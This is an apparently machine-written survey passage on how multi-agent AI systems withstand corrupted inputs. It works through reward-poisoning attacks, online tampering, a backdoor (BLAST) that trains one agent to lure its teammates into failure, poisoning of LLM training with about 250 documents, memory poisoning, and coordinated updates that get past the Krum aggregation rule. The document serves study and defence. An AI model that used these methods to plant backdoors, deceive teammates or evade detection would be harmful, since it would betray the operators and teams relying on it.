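# Resilience of Multi-Agent AI Decision Systems to Poisoned and Corrupted Inputs

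## What is a multi-agent decision system, and how can its inputs be corrupted?

A multi-agent decision system is a group of two or more agents whose separate choices together determine an outcome. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a mobile robot, a controller in a small power grid, or a language model that books flights. Agents depend on data from elsewhere, which can be false. A corrupted input is any false data that reaches an agent while it learns or works, whether an attacker put it there or a sensor failed. Researchers who study resilience to corrupted inputs examine how such data affects the whole group's decisions and what limits the damage.

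### A team of warehouse robots

A simulated warehouse that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) released with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* has all the basic parts of a multi-agent decision system. Two to four robots move around a grid, find the shelves needed for customers' orders, carry them to a workstation and then put them back. Each robot is an agent, and its observation covers only a 3×3 patch of the grid. According to *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), which uses the same test bed, the observation includes the robot's own position, heading and load, the position and heading of any nearby robot, and the shelves in the patch, each marked as wanted or not. The robot's possible actions are to move forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf. The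 reward is a number that the simulator gives to the whole team for completed deliveries only. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

Nobody writes these policies by hand. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the average of

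$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery a hundred steps away is worth a little over a third of an immediate one. The warehouse is a hard place to learn because a robot has to get a long series of actions right before it receives any reward at all.

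When robots learn at the same time, a change in one robot's behavior can undermine what the others have learned, so a turn that worked yesterday causes a jam today. The usual remedy is to train the robots together and have them act separately, an approach that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dominant for cooperative teams. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that training typically runs in a simulator because the trainer has access there to information that no single robot will have on the real floor. Many methods use this information to fit a critic, a function $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that estimates how good the joint action of all $N$ robots is when the whole floor is in state $s$. The trainer uses the critic to adjust every robot's policy and then discards it, after which each robot acts on its own observation alone, $a_i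 \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$. A false record in the training data can therefore affect every policy at once through the shared critic, whereas a false observation during operation starts with one robot and may not spread to the others.

Teams of language-model agents look different but have the same skeleton. A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools, memory and messages to other agents. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give the example of a flight-booking system in which one agent turns a traveller's request into a structured query, another searches for flights and a third takes the payment. With some indices left out, their description of an agent is the update

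$$(m_t, y_t) \sim p(m_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's memory after step $t$ and $y_t$ is its output, both drawn with probabilities $p$ that depend on the old memory and the new input. The input $x_t$ combines what connected agents produced one step earlier with feedback from outside, such as a person's instruction. One agent's false output therefore becomes another's input a step later, so if the search agent invents a fare, the payment agent charges the wrong amount. And because the old memory $m_{t-1}$ enters every update, a false entry can keep affecting decisions long after its source has stopped sending input.

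### Where false data gets in

An attacker's first opportunity to corrupt the inputs is during training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides attacks on machine learning into those made during training and those made on a system already in use. It places poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of a model's training data, in the first group. In reinforcement learning, that data includes the rewards. If someone altered the warehouse simulator so that it also rewarded the robots for leaving shelves in the aisle, they would learn to block the aisle and would keep doing so after the tampering ended. Poisoning can also produce a backdoor, a subtler effect in which the behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker then needs access at both stages, first to plant the behaviour and later to present the trigger. NIST notes that no other attack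 in the literature requires both.

Once the agents are running, the obvious target is the observation a policy receives, which is often the output of a long processing chain. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) traces such a chain for a self-driving vehicle. Camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar each feed their own detector or tracker, a fusion step merges the results, and prediction, planning and control follow. An attacker might alter the finished observation inside the computer, or might corrupt the sensor feed, the raw stream at the start of the chain, for instance by sticking a printed patch on a real object so that the camera's detector misreads it. The second route needs no access to the vehicle's software, but the false signal has to remain effective through every later step, including any comparison between camera and radar.

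Messages can carry corrupted information to agents whose own sensors work correctly. A robot that observes only nine cells has no first-hand knowledge of the rest of the floor. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) points out that agents with such limited views need communication to coordinate. Their limited views also make it hard to check the messages they receive. For example, a robot at the far end of the building cannot look down aisle seven to check a message saying it is blocked.

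Stored memory matters most for language-model agents. Memory poisoning means writing false content into an agent's memory, which the agent later retrieves and acts on. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of weaknesses in AI agents published by the security organisation OWASP. The list has separate entries for memory poisoning, forged messages between agents, and false signals that cascade through automated pipelines. Many entries are linked to named incidents, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini under memory poisoning. The list is based on the judgement of several hundred contributors, so it is decent evidence that practitioners encounter these problems, but it provides no evidence of how often.

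### Faults, attacks and the perturbation budget

A lidar with a dirty lens and a lidar under attack may produce the same wrong number, but the dirty lens is an unintentional fault, while the attack is what NIST calls "deliberate interference". Faults can be severe, but they don't target the system's weak points. An attacker looks for a weak point and waits for the worst moment. A team of agents that copes with random noise of a given size may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses an error of the same size.

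A claim that a system withstands attack means little without a description of what the attacker knows, can reach and can change. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none, though the attacker may be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's design but not its learned parameters. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but evaluators use them to test the worst case.

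Reach describes whether the attacker can access training data, inputs during operation, the model's parameters or its source code, and, in a group, how many agents the attacker can access. The last item is the perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change to an input that an attacker is assumed able to make. For example, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested observations with a budget of 0.1 when the disturbance affected all agents and 0.2 when it affected only one. For manipulated actions, it used a mixture, $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, in which the disturbed policy $\hat{\pi}$ has weight $\epsilon$. Such budgets suit numerical data but work poorly for language, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A budget for language-model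 agents therefore has to count something else, such as forged messages or false records in memory.

### Robustness and recovery

"Resilience" is a slippery word in this field. Some authors use it as a synonym for robustness and others for the ability to bounce back. It helps to keep two quantities apart. Robustness is how much performance a system keeps while its inputs are corrupted, and recovery is how well it regains performance after the corruption stops. Li and colleagues give a formula for each, though they call recovery "resilience", a word better kept for the two together. In compact notation, their robustness is

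$$\text{robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,[\,V(s_0, u)\,]$$

$V(s_0, u)$ is the expected return from before, for a team with fixed policies that starts in state $s_0$ and works under disturbance $u$. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $s_0$ is an ordinary starting state, and $u$ is drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible disturbances. The disturbance stays active for the whole episode. Recovery is

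$$\text{recovery} = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,[\,V(s_u, \text{no disturbance})\,]$$

The episode now begins in a damaged state $s_u$, of the kind the disturbance produces, and no further disturbance occurs.

Li and colleagues use a city's power grid as an example. On a normal day the grid has to handle sensor noise, small voltage fluctuations and local changes in demand, and it is robust if it runs stably despite them. An earthquake or a major short circuit may black out whole districts. Robustness is then how much supply survives, and recovery is how well the grid stabilises and resumes service afterwards. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. Li and colleagues describe some policies that recover from a wide range of bad starting points but fail under persistent noise, and others that do the reverse.

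Both formulas give a return, not a share of clean performance (performance when no input is corrupted). A team that falls from 100 to 60 therefore scores higher than one that holds steady at 50, although the second has kept more of its clean performance. Both formulas also take an outer average over disturbances, whereas much work on robust learning takes the worst case, replacing $\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}$ with a minimum over $u \in \mathcal{U}$. Suppose ten disturbances are equally likely, and a team makes 90 deliveries under nine of them and none under the tenth. Its average is 81 and its worst case is 0. The average is a fair summary if faults arrive by chance, but the worst case is the relevant number if an attacker can choose among the ten disturbances.

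### Combining several reports

Groups often have to merge several reports of the same thing into one value, and the aggregation rule, the method by which they do so, can matter more than the quality of the sensors. Suppose five robots report the distance to the same obstacle as 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000 metres. The mean is 208. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 10. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest; dropping one from each end leaves 10, 10 and 11, or about 10.3. The rules come apart further as more readings go bad:

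| Readings | Mean | Trimmed mean (one off each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 10, 11, 1000 | 208 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 9, 10, 10, 1000, 1000 | 405.8 | 340 | 10 |
| 9, 10, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 603.8 | 670 | 1000 |

The breakdown point measures this as the smallest share of the values that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather (2007) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and its simple version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. For five readings, the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean, 2/5 for this trimmed mean and 3/5 for the median. For $n$ readings, the median's is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Some texts, such as the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), instead use the largest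 share that the estimate tolerates, which gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median of five readings. Under both conventions, the median's breakdown point approaches one half as the group grows.

No sensible rule can tolerate corruption in half of its inputs. Suppose three of six readings are near 10 and three are near 1010. The readings near 10 could be honest and the others forged, or the reverse. A rule that tolerated three forged readings would have to return a value near 10 in the first case and near 1010 in the second, which is impossible because the six numbers are the same in both. This argument assumes only that adding 1000 to every reading adds 1000 to the result. A rule that always returns 10 avoids the limit, but it is useless because it ignores the readings.

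Reports with several components, such as positions on a floor, can be harder to protect. Davies and Gather consider three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the estimate has to follow every rotation, stretch or skew of the coordinates, symmetry forces it to the centre of the triangle. Moving one corner far away then moves the estimate with it, so one bad report in three is enough to corrupt the result. Rules that give up part of this requirement can still hold up until about half the reports are bad.

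The breakdown point also measures only how much corruption it takes to cause unlimited error. If two low forgeries are added to honest readings of 9, 10 and 11, the median falls from 10 to 9. This is not a breakdown in the technical sense, but the error may be enough to cause a scrape against a shelf. The analysis also assumes that all agents work from the same list of reports. A Byzantine agent, which may behave arbitrarily, can violate this assumption by telling different agents different things.

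### Is a group safer than a single agent?

The main reason to expect a group of agents to be safer than a single agent is redundancy. If one of five robots gets a faulty range reading, a sound aggregation rule can use the other four readings to discard it, while a lone robot with one sensor has nothing to compare the reading with. Actions can be redundant too. According to *Finding the Weakest Link*, changing what one agent does may not be enough to harm the team, because different actions often lead to similar outcomes. A group can also exclude a member. In the framework of Tian and colleagues, feedback about unreliable agents leads the system to cut their connections.

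However, redundancy helps only when the members' information overlaps and their errors are reasonably independent, and real teams often fail to meet these conditions. In the warehouse with 3×3 views, a robot may be the only one that can see what is in its aisle, so there is no majority to correct a false observation. Papoudakis and colleagues describe parameter sharing, a common practice in which all agents run the same network with the same learned parameters. An input that misleads one of these agents may well mislead the others. Five language-model agents built on one model may have the same problem.

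Agents also depend on one another, so corrupting one agent's input can harm the whole team. In one game that Papoudakis and colleagues use as a test problem, two agents each choose one of three actions and share the payoff. The best pair of actions gives 11 points, but if either agent alone switches from that pair to its second action, both receive −30. An attacker who causes that switch once therefore lowers the team's payoff by 41 points, even though the other agent chose correctly. Physical systems can fail in a similar way. *DeepFleet* (2025) presents Amazon Robotics models trained on movement data from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. It attributes congestion, deadlocks and "traffic waves" to the coupling between robots on a floor. Such jams can happen without an attacker, but a robot that stops because of one false reading can also start one, and robots with working sensors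 then queue behind it.

A group of agents therefore has more sources of evidence than a single agent but also more ways to fail, and we cannot tell from the definitions alone which matters more. Tian and colleagues treat it as an open question whether interaction between agents amplifies or suppresses weaknesses. The answer probably depends on how much the agents' information overlaps and how tightly their tasks are linked.

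## What does poisoned training data do to agents that learn together, and can they learn well despite it?

An attacker who falsifies a team's training records can decide what the whole team will do. Most of the theory concerns false rewards. If the attacker changes only the rewards, every recorded position and movement stays the same, so the file still looks like an ordinary log.

### Rewards that make the wrong choice look best

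In offline reinforcement learning, agents learn from a fixed file of past episodes and try nothing out for themselves. Each record holds a state, a joint action and the reward each agent received. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the cheapest way to falsify those rewards so that every agent adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. Their attacker assumes very little about the learners, only that no agent will pick an action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. So the attacker tries to make the target action strictly dominant. It has to pay more than every alternative, by at least a margin $\iota$, against every combination of the other agents' actions. For a game with a single round, the problem is

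$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \left|r_i^{(k)} - r_i^{\dagger(k)}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) \ge R_i^\dagger(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota$$

for every agent $i$, every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is agent $i$'s true reward in record $k$, the dagger marks poisoned values, $R_i^\dagger$ is the average poisoned reward for a joint action, and $\pi_i^\dagger$ is the action the attacker wants. Poisoned rewards must also stay within the normal range, from $-b$ to $b$. All of this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large.

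Suppose two warehouse robots each choose aisle A or aisle B and always receive the same payoff as each other. The training data contains one record of each of the four joint actions.

| Joint action | True reward to each robot | Poisoned reward to each robot |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 6 | 6 |

Both robots should choose A, but the attacker wants each to prefer B by a margin of at least 1, whatever the other does. If the second robot chooses B, the first already prefers B, which earns it 6 rather than 0. If the second robot chooses A, the first earns 10 for A and 0 for B, so the attacker must change its rewards by 11 to close the gap and add the margin. The second robot's rewards need the same change, so the smallest total change that makes B dominant for both by this margin is 22. One way to do this is to lower each robot's reward from 10 to −1 when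 both choose A.

A team trained on this file will choose BB on the real floor. Because the attacker never changes the BB records, the team will receive exactly the 6 points it learned to expect. Nobody monitoring its rewards would see anything wrong, even though the team gives up 4 points every round.

An attacker who poisons each agent's data as if that agent were alone has to change the data more to get the same result. Wu and colleagues give a game in which two agents get 3 each if both take action 1 and nothing if both take action 2. If they differ, the one that took action 2 gets 2 and the other gets 1. Action 1 is already dominant, so an attacker who wants the agents to choose it doesn't need to change anything. But an attacker who ignores the partner sees only that action 1 earns 3 or 1, while action 2 earns 2 or 0. If rewards of 1 and 2 happen to be more common in the data, action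 2 looks better, and the attacker makes unnecessary changes.

Dominance gets expensive as the team grows. With two actions each, two agents give the attacker four comparisons to get right (each agent's two actions, against each choice of the partner), and ten agents give 5,120. On some files the attacker has to pay for every one of them, so the cost rises exponentially with the number of agents. Long episodes also make the attack harder. Careful learners allow for uncertainty in their estimates, and against them the attacker needs the *lowest* plausible value of the target action to beat the *highest* plausible value of any other. Wu and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever

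$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\rho$ is the largest error the learner allows for in an estimated reward. With $b = 10$ and a margin of 1, a one-step game tolerates errors up to 9.5, but a nine-step game only up to 1.9. More records mean smaller errors, so a rich dataset, the thing every engineer wants, is also easier to poison decisively. If the file never records some joint action, there are learners this attacker cannot force at all.

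An attacker can change the rewards less if it assumes more about the agents. In the two-aisle example, it could lower the AA reward for the first robot only, a change of 11, which is half of what the earlier attack required. B then becomes the dominant choice for that robot. If the second robot foresees this, it will choose B too, because it would get 6 instead of 0. But to foresee the first robot's choice, the second robot has to know the first robot's rewards.

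The attack that changes the data less creates a false Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by switching alone. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, solved the problem for two agents with exactly opposed interests. The false equilibrium must be the only one, since agents facing several might settle on another. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the true equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose the attacker rewrites two of the nine outcomes so that rock beats paper, whichever player holds the rock. The total change is 4, counting each outcome once. Both players now learn to play rock every time, and in the real game anyone who plays paper beats them. Rock isn't strictly dominant in the false game, because scissors does just as well against paper. The attacker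 only has to control outcomes in which at least one player chooses rock, so the dataset doesn't need to cover every joint action.

Both attacks assume an attacker who can read and edit the whole data file but doesn't know the exact learning algorithm. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack on a single agent that also requires no knowledge of the environment and works much better than random tampering. All of this is older theory and simulation. It shows what is possible in principle, and that agreement among agents is no evidence that they have learned the right thing.

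### Tampering while the agents learn

Agents that learn by trial and error generate fresh data, but this may not correct their mistakes if an attacker corrupts the data as they collect it. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment and can replace an agent's action before it takes effect or a reward before it arrives. They call an attack successful and efficient if the number of times agents depart from the attacker's target policy and the total amount of tampering both shrink toward zero relative to the number of steps as training continues.

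To limit the total amount of tampering, the attacker has to leave the agents alone whenever they behave as desired, and this restriction can defeat the attack. An attacker who can only swap actions punishes disobedience by substituting a worse action, which is impossible if the target policy is already the worst outcome for some agent. An attacker who can only change rewards, and has to keep them between 0 and 1, may be unable to punish disobedience enough. Suppose a disobedient step tends to take a robot to a part of the floor where even obedient behaviour receives a reward of 0.9, while the target route mostly leads to places where the reward is 0.1. The attacker can cut the reward for the disobedient step to 0, but the 0.9 afterwards still makes the step worthwhile. If chance also brings obedient robots to that part of the floor now and then, the attacker would have to keep falsifying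 the 0.9 for as long as the system runs.

Liu and Lai proved that games of both kinds exist, even for an attacker with full knowledge. With both powers together, the obstacles disappear. Whenever an agent disobeys, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The world then moves on exactly as if the agent had obeyed, so disobedience never leads anywhere better, and it always pays less. This attacker needs to know only the target policy, provided the target always earns some positive reward. The expected tampering is at most

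$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

where $m$ is the number of agents, $R_{\min}$ is the smallest average reward under the target policy, and $\mathcal{R}(T)$ bounds each agent's regret over $T$ steps, i.e. how much reward it loses against the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Take two agents, $R_{\min} = 0.5$ and a regret of $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps the bound is 8,000, less than one unit of tampering per hundred steps. Notice that a better learner has lower regret and is therefore *cheaper* to mislead.

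So when can an attacker succeed with rewards alone? Liu and Lai gave conditions that are sufficient but possibly too strict. An exact answer arrived in 2026, for a single learner. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, studied linear decision processes, in which the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, and the probabilities of the next state are linear in the same features. Their test looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target action the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

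$$\max \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a), \qquad \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta$$

for every state the target policy reaches and every other action $a$, with a limit on the size of $\theta^\dagger$. $Q$ is the expected return from taking an action and then continuing. The equality leaves the rewards for obedient behaviour unchanged, as cheapness demands. A cheap attack exists if and only if the best $\epsilon$ is positive.

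A one-step example shows how a problem's structure can prevent an attack. A robot chooses between half loads and full loads, and the reward is 0.8 times the load, so it is 0.4 for a half load and 0.8 for a full load. The attacker wants the robot to choose half loads but must leave their reward at 0.4. If the learner assumes that reward is proportional to load, a reward of 0.4 for half a load fixes the multiplier at 0.8, and the estimated reward for a full load is still 0.8. The best margin $\epsilon$ the attacker can achieve for half loads is −0.4, so the attack fails. If the learner instead keeps a separate estimate for each load, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for full loads, and half loads win by 0.4.

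Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the protected cases intrinsically robust, because even against an ordinary learning algorithm, the total corruption an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They also fitted linear representations to more complicated environments and found that their test separated the easy targets from the hard ones, though they warn that a guarantee for the fitted model may not carry over to the environment itself. I expect a team version of the test to be harder to write down, because the attacker must also control what each agent expects of the others.

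### A backdoor in one team member

Reward poisoning of this kind changes a team's behaviour all the time, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour nearly intact until a trigger appears, so tests in ordinary conditions tend to miss it. Early backdoors for single agents used a visible trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a game screen. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger instead, so an attacker can set it off by playing against the victim, without access to the victim's observations. Such triggers are hard to find because a defender has to recognise a subtle pattern spread over several moves (*Plan2Cleanse*, 2026). The attack is also harder to carry out when agents see only part of their environment, because the victim may not be able to see the agent whose actions are supposed to trigger the backdoor (Chen, Qiu and Zhang,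 2026, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*).

MARNet (2022) attacked cooperative teams by combining a trigger with altered actions and rewards. One4All (2023) poisoned a team by manipulating a single agent's observations or rewards. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of the three. Its attack extends a version that *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) tested on a narrower set of methods.

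In BLAST, the attacker starts with a fully trained team and retrains one agent while keeping the others frozen. In 2 or 5 per cent of the retraining episodes, depending on the game, an enemy unit performs the trigger, a sequence of four or five moves at set distances from that agent. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the agent receives a false reward with two equally weighted parts. The first is for bringing its teammates' observations closer to a recorded moment of failure, which the attacker finds by searching old episodes for the lowest team reward. The second is for each teammate whose next action it changes. To measure those changes, the attacker runs the simulator with the agent behaving normally, rewinds it, and runs it again with the harmful action. The agent learns to mislead its teammates, which does far more damage than simply playing badly.

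Fang and colleagues tested the attack on teams of agents trained with three standard methods, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles against scripted enemies. Teams without a backdoor won 95 to 98 per cent of battles. The table gives the win rates of teams with one backdoored member, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Battle | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
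|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 93.7% → 3.1% | 93.5% → 4.6% | 91.6% → 18.4% |
| 3 agents | 95.5% → 0% | 95.2% → 0% | 94.1% → 13.2% |
| 5 agents, two types | 93.6% → 4.3% | 92.8% → 1.9% | 90.8% → 16.7% |

The result for eight agents is more striking than the one for three, where the attacker controls a third of the team and a heavy loss is less surprising. Recordings of the larger battles show the backdoored agent leaving the fight while staying in its teammates' sight. Some of them follow it into bad positions, and the enemy picks off the rest. Fang and colleagues saw a milder effect in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents surround moving targets. The agents caught fewer targets during the attack, and most didn't recover promptly afterward because they were in the wrong places.

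These tests assume a powerful attacker who can retrain an agent, run the team in a simulator that can be rewound, and steer an enemy unit precisely. That assumption fits a company that buys a trained policy from an untrustworthy supplier much better than it fits developers who train their own agents on their own machines. MAPPO's clean win rates also fell by up to 7 percentage points, which a buyer with a trusted version for comparison might notice.

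Detection is still weak. Fang and colleagues tried two methods that defenders of image classifiers use, both of which look for poisoned samples as a separate cluster or as outliers in a network's internal activity. Given 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones, neither method could tell them apart. A newer approach ignores the trigger and watches the agent's output. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, calculate a drift score at each step,

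$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the policy gives to action $k$ at step $t$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs, and $\epsilon$ is here just a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an agent normally turns left with probability 0.2, give or take 0.05, and now does so with probability 0.35, that action alone adds 4.5 to the score. When the score stays high for several steps in a row, the guard starts replacing some of the agent's actions with typical ones from clean runs.

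Yu and colleagues report that BehaviorGuard beats earlier defences for both single agents and groups, and it requires no retraining. But the defender needs records of clean behaviour, which a buyer of a suspect policy may not have. The detector's threshold is the 95th percentile of clean runs, so by construction it flags about one clean run in twenty. The abnormal pattern also varies between games. Backdoored policies had more scattered scores than clean ones in the single-player game Breakout, but their scores were abnormally close together in a two-player sumo contest. Three of BehaviorGuard's authors also worked on BLAST, so it would be valuable for outsiders to test the defence against an adaptive attacker who trains the backdoor to keep the drift score low.

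### Poisoning the model that every agent shares

Teams of language-model agents seldom learn together in the way the StarCraft teams do, but if the members run on the same underlying model, a backdoor in it is present in all of them. (Memory poisoning is a separate danger, since it needs no access to training.)

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). A hundred documents did not work reliably. The researchers trained each model from scratch on an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest saw over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250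 documents were roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training text. These results are evidence against the earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control some fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

They planted a narrow behaviour. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random fragments. The trained models wrote normally until they met the trigger, then produced gibberish. This makes a model useless on demand, but it is far from making an agent transfer money to a thief. The researchers said they didn't know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. When they poisoned fine-tuning (the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task), the effect similarly depended on the number of poisoned samples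 rather than their share. The behaviours they targeted there included compliance with harmful requests. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

I think the constant count matters more than the figure of 250, which applies only to one easy target. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs doesn't grow with the dataset, collecting more clean text won't protect a model by diluting them. Adding agents to a team built on one model won't protect it either, unless some of them run on a model with different training data.

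### Learning from data that is partly false

Corruption-robust learning is the study of how well a team can learn from a suspect file when an attacker may change any fraction $\epsilon$ of the records. Some loss is unavoidable in this setting, however the team learns.

Suppose the same two robots now get a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and learn from a file of 1,600 records, 400 for each joint action. The attacker may change 5 per cent of the records, which is 80. BB succeeds half the time. AA succeeds 60 per cent of the time in one possible warehouse and 40 per cent in another. To rule out chance, assume the records match these rates exactly, with 240 successes for AA in the first warehouse and 160 in the second. The attacker turns 80 of AA's successes into failures in the first warehouse and changes nothing in the second. The two files are now identical, so any learning method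 must give the same answer for both, and in one of the warehouses that answer loses a tenth of a success per round. Choosing between AA and BB at random only halves the worst loss. More data doesn't help, because the number of records the attacker can change grows with the file.

Poisoning is worse for teams because they have more joint actions. Four robots with two choices each have 16 joint actions, which leaves 100 records for each. The same 80 changes can now shift the success rate of one joint action by 80 percentage points instead of 20. In general, an attacker can shift an estimate by about $\epsilon$ times the number of quantities that the learner has to estimate separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved this for one learner in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With $d$ features, a loss proportional to $d\epsilon$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even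 if the attacker changes only rewards.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extended the question to two agents with opposed interests. They proved a lower bound on any learner's error and built learning methods whose error stays close to that bound as $\epsilon$, the corrupted fraction of the data, varies. The methods use estimates that a minority of bad records cannot shift far. They are also deliberately pessimistic, in that each player values a policy at the low end of the range the data allow, so a few favorable records can't make a poorly documented policy look attractive.

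These guarantees hold even against an attacker who knows the method, but they require the game to be linear, or close to it, and the useful policies to appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for a single learner with poor data coverage, no method can adapt to an unknown $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ has to be known in advance. In practice, the defender doesn't know what fraction of the data is false. The guarantees also don't rule out backdoors. They bound the return in ordinary play, which a backdoor barely lowers because its trigger almost never occurs there, so a learner can meet its bound and still have a backdoor.

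More recent work offers experimental results instead of proofs. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained an agent that chooses each action by reading a log of its past actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. Because the agent learns while it operates, false rewards can harm it even after training. Sasnauskas and colleagues therefore trained it to predict the best action from a corrupted log. Each attacker in a population learned to lower the agent's true reward by falsifying the logged rewards, with a penalty for exceeding a budget. The agent did better than established robust algorithms on simple choice problems against attackers that learn, and they report that the benefit extends to adaptive attackers and longer tasks. The training needs clean versions of the environment and a source of correct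 actions, which simulators can supply but real workplaces often can't. The method was also designed for a single agent. As far as I can tell, the theory for groups is still strongest for two players, and there is no comparable guarantee for a team of ten cooperating robots.

### Combining updates from many learners

Robots in different buildings may train one shared model without pooling their data. Each sends an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and a server combines the updates. A Byzantine member can send any update, so the server needs a robust aggregation rule, such as taking the median or trimmed mean for each parameter. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced another classic rule, Krum. With $n$ learners, of which at most $f$ are corrupt, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n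 - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$.

Krum handles extreme forgeries well, but small coordinated ones can defeat it. Suppose five honest learners propose to change a parameter by 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, because each has seen slightly different data. Their mean is 1.0. Two corrupt learners join, so $n = 7$, $f = 2$ and each score uses three neighbours. If both send −100, each gets a score of about 20,000 and Krum rejects them. If both instead send 0.2, they exactly match an honest update, and nothing in the list looks forged. All three copies of 0.2 score 0.16, the next best score is 0.48, and Krum picks 0.2, a fifth of the honest mean. The median and the trimmed mean (two off each end) do somewhat better, giving 0.6.

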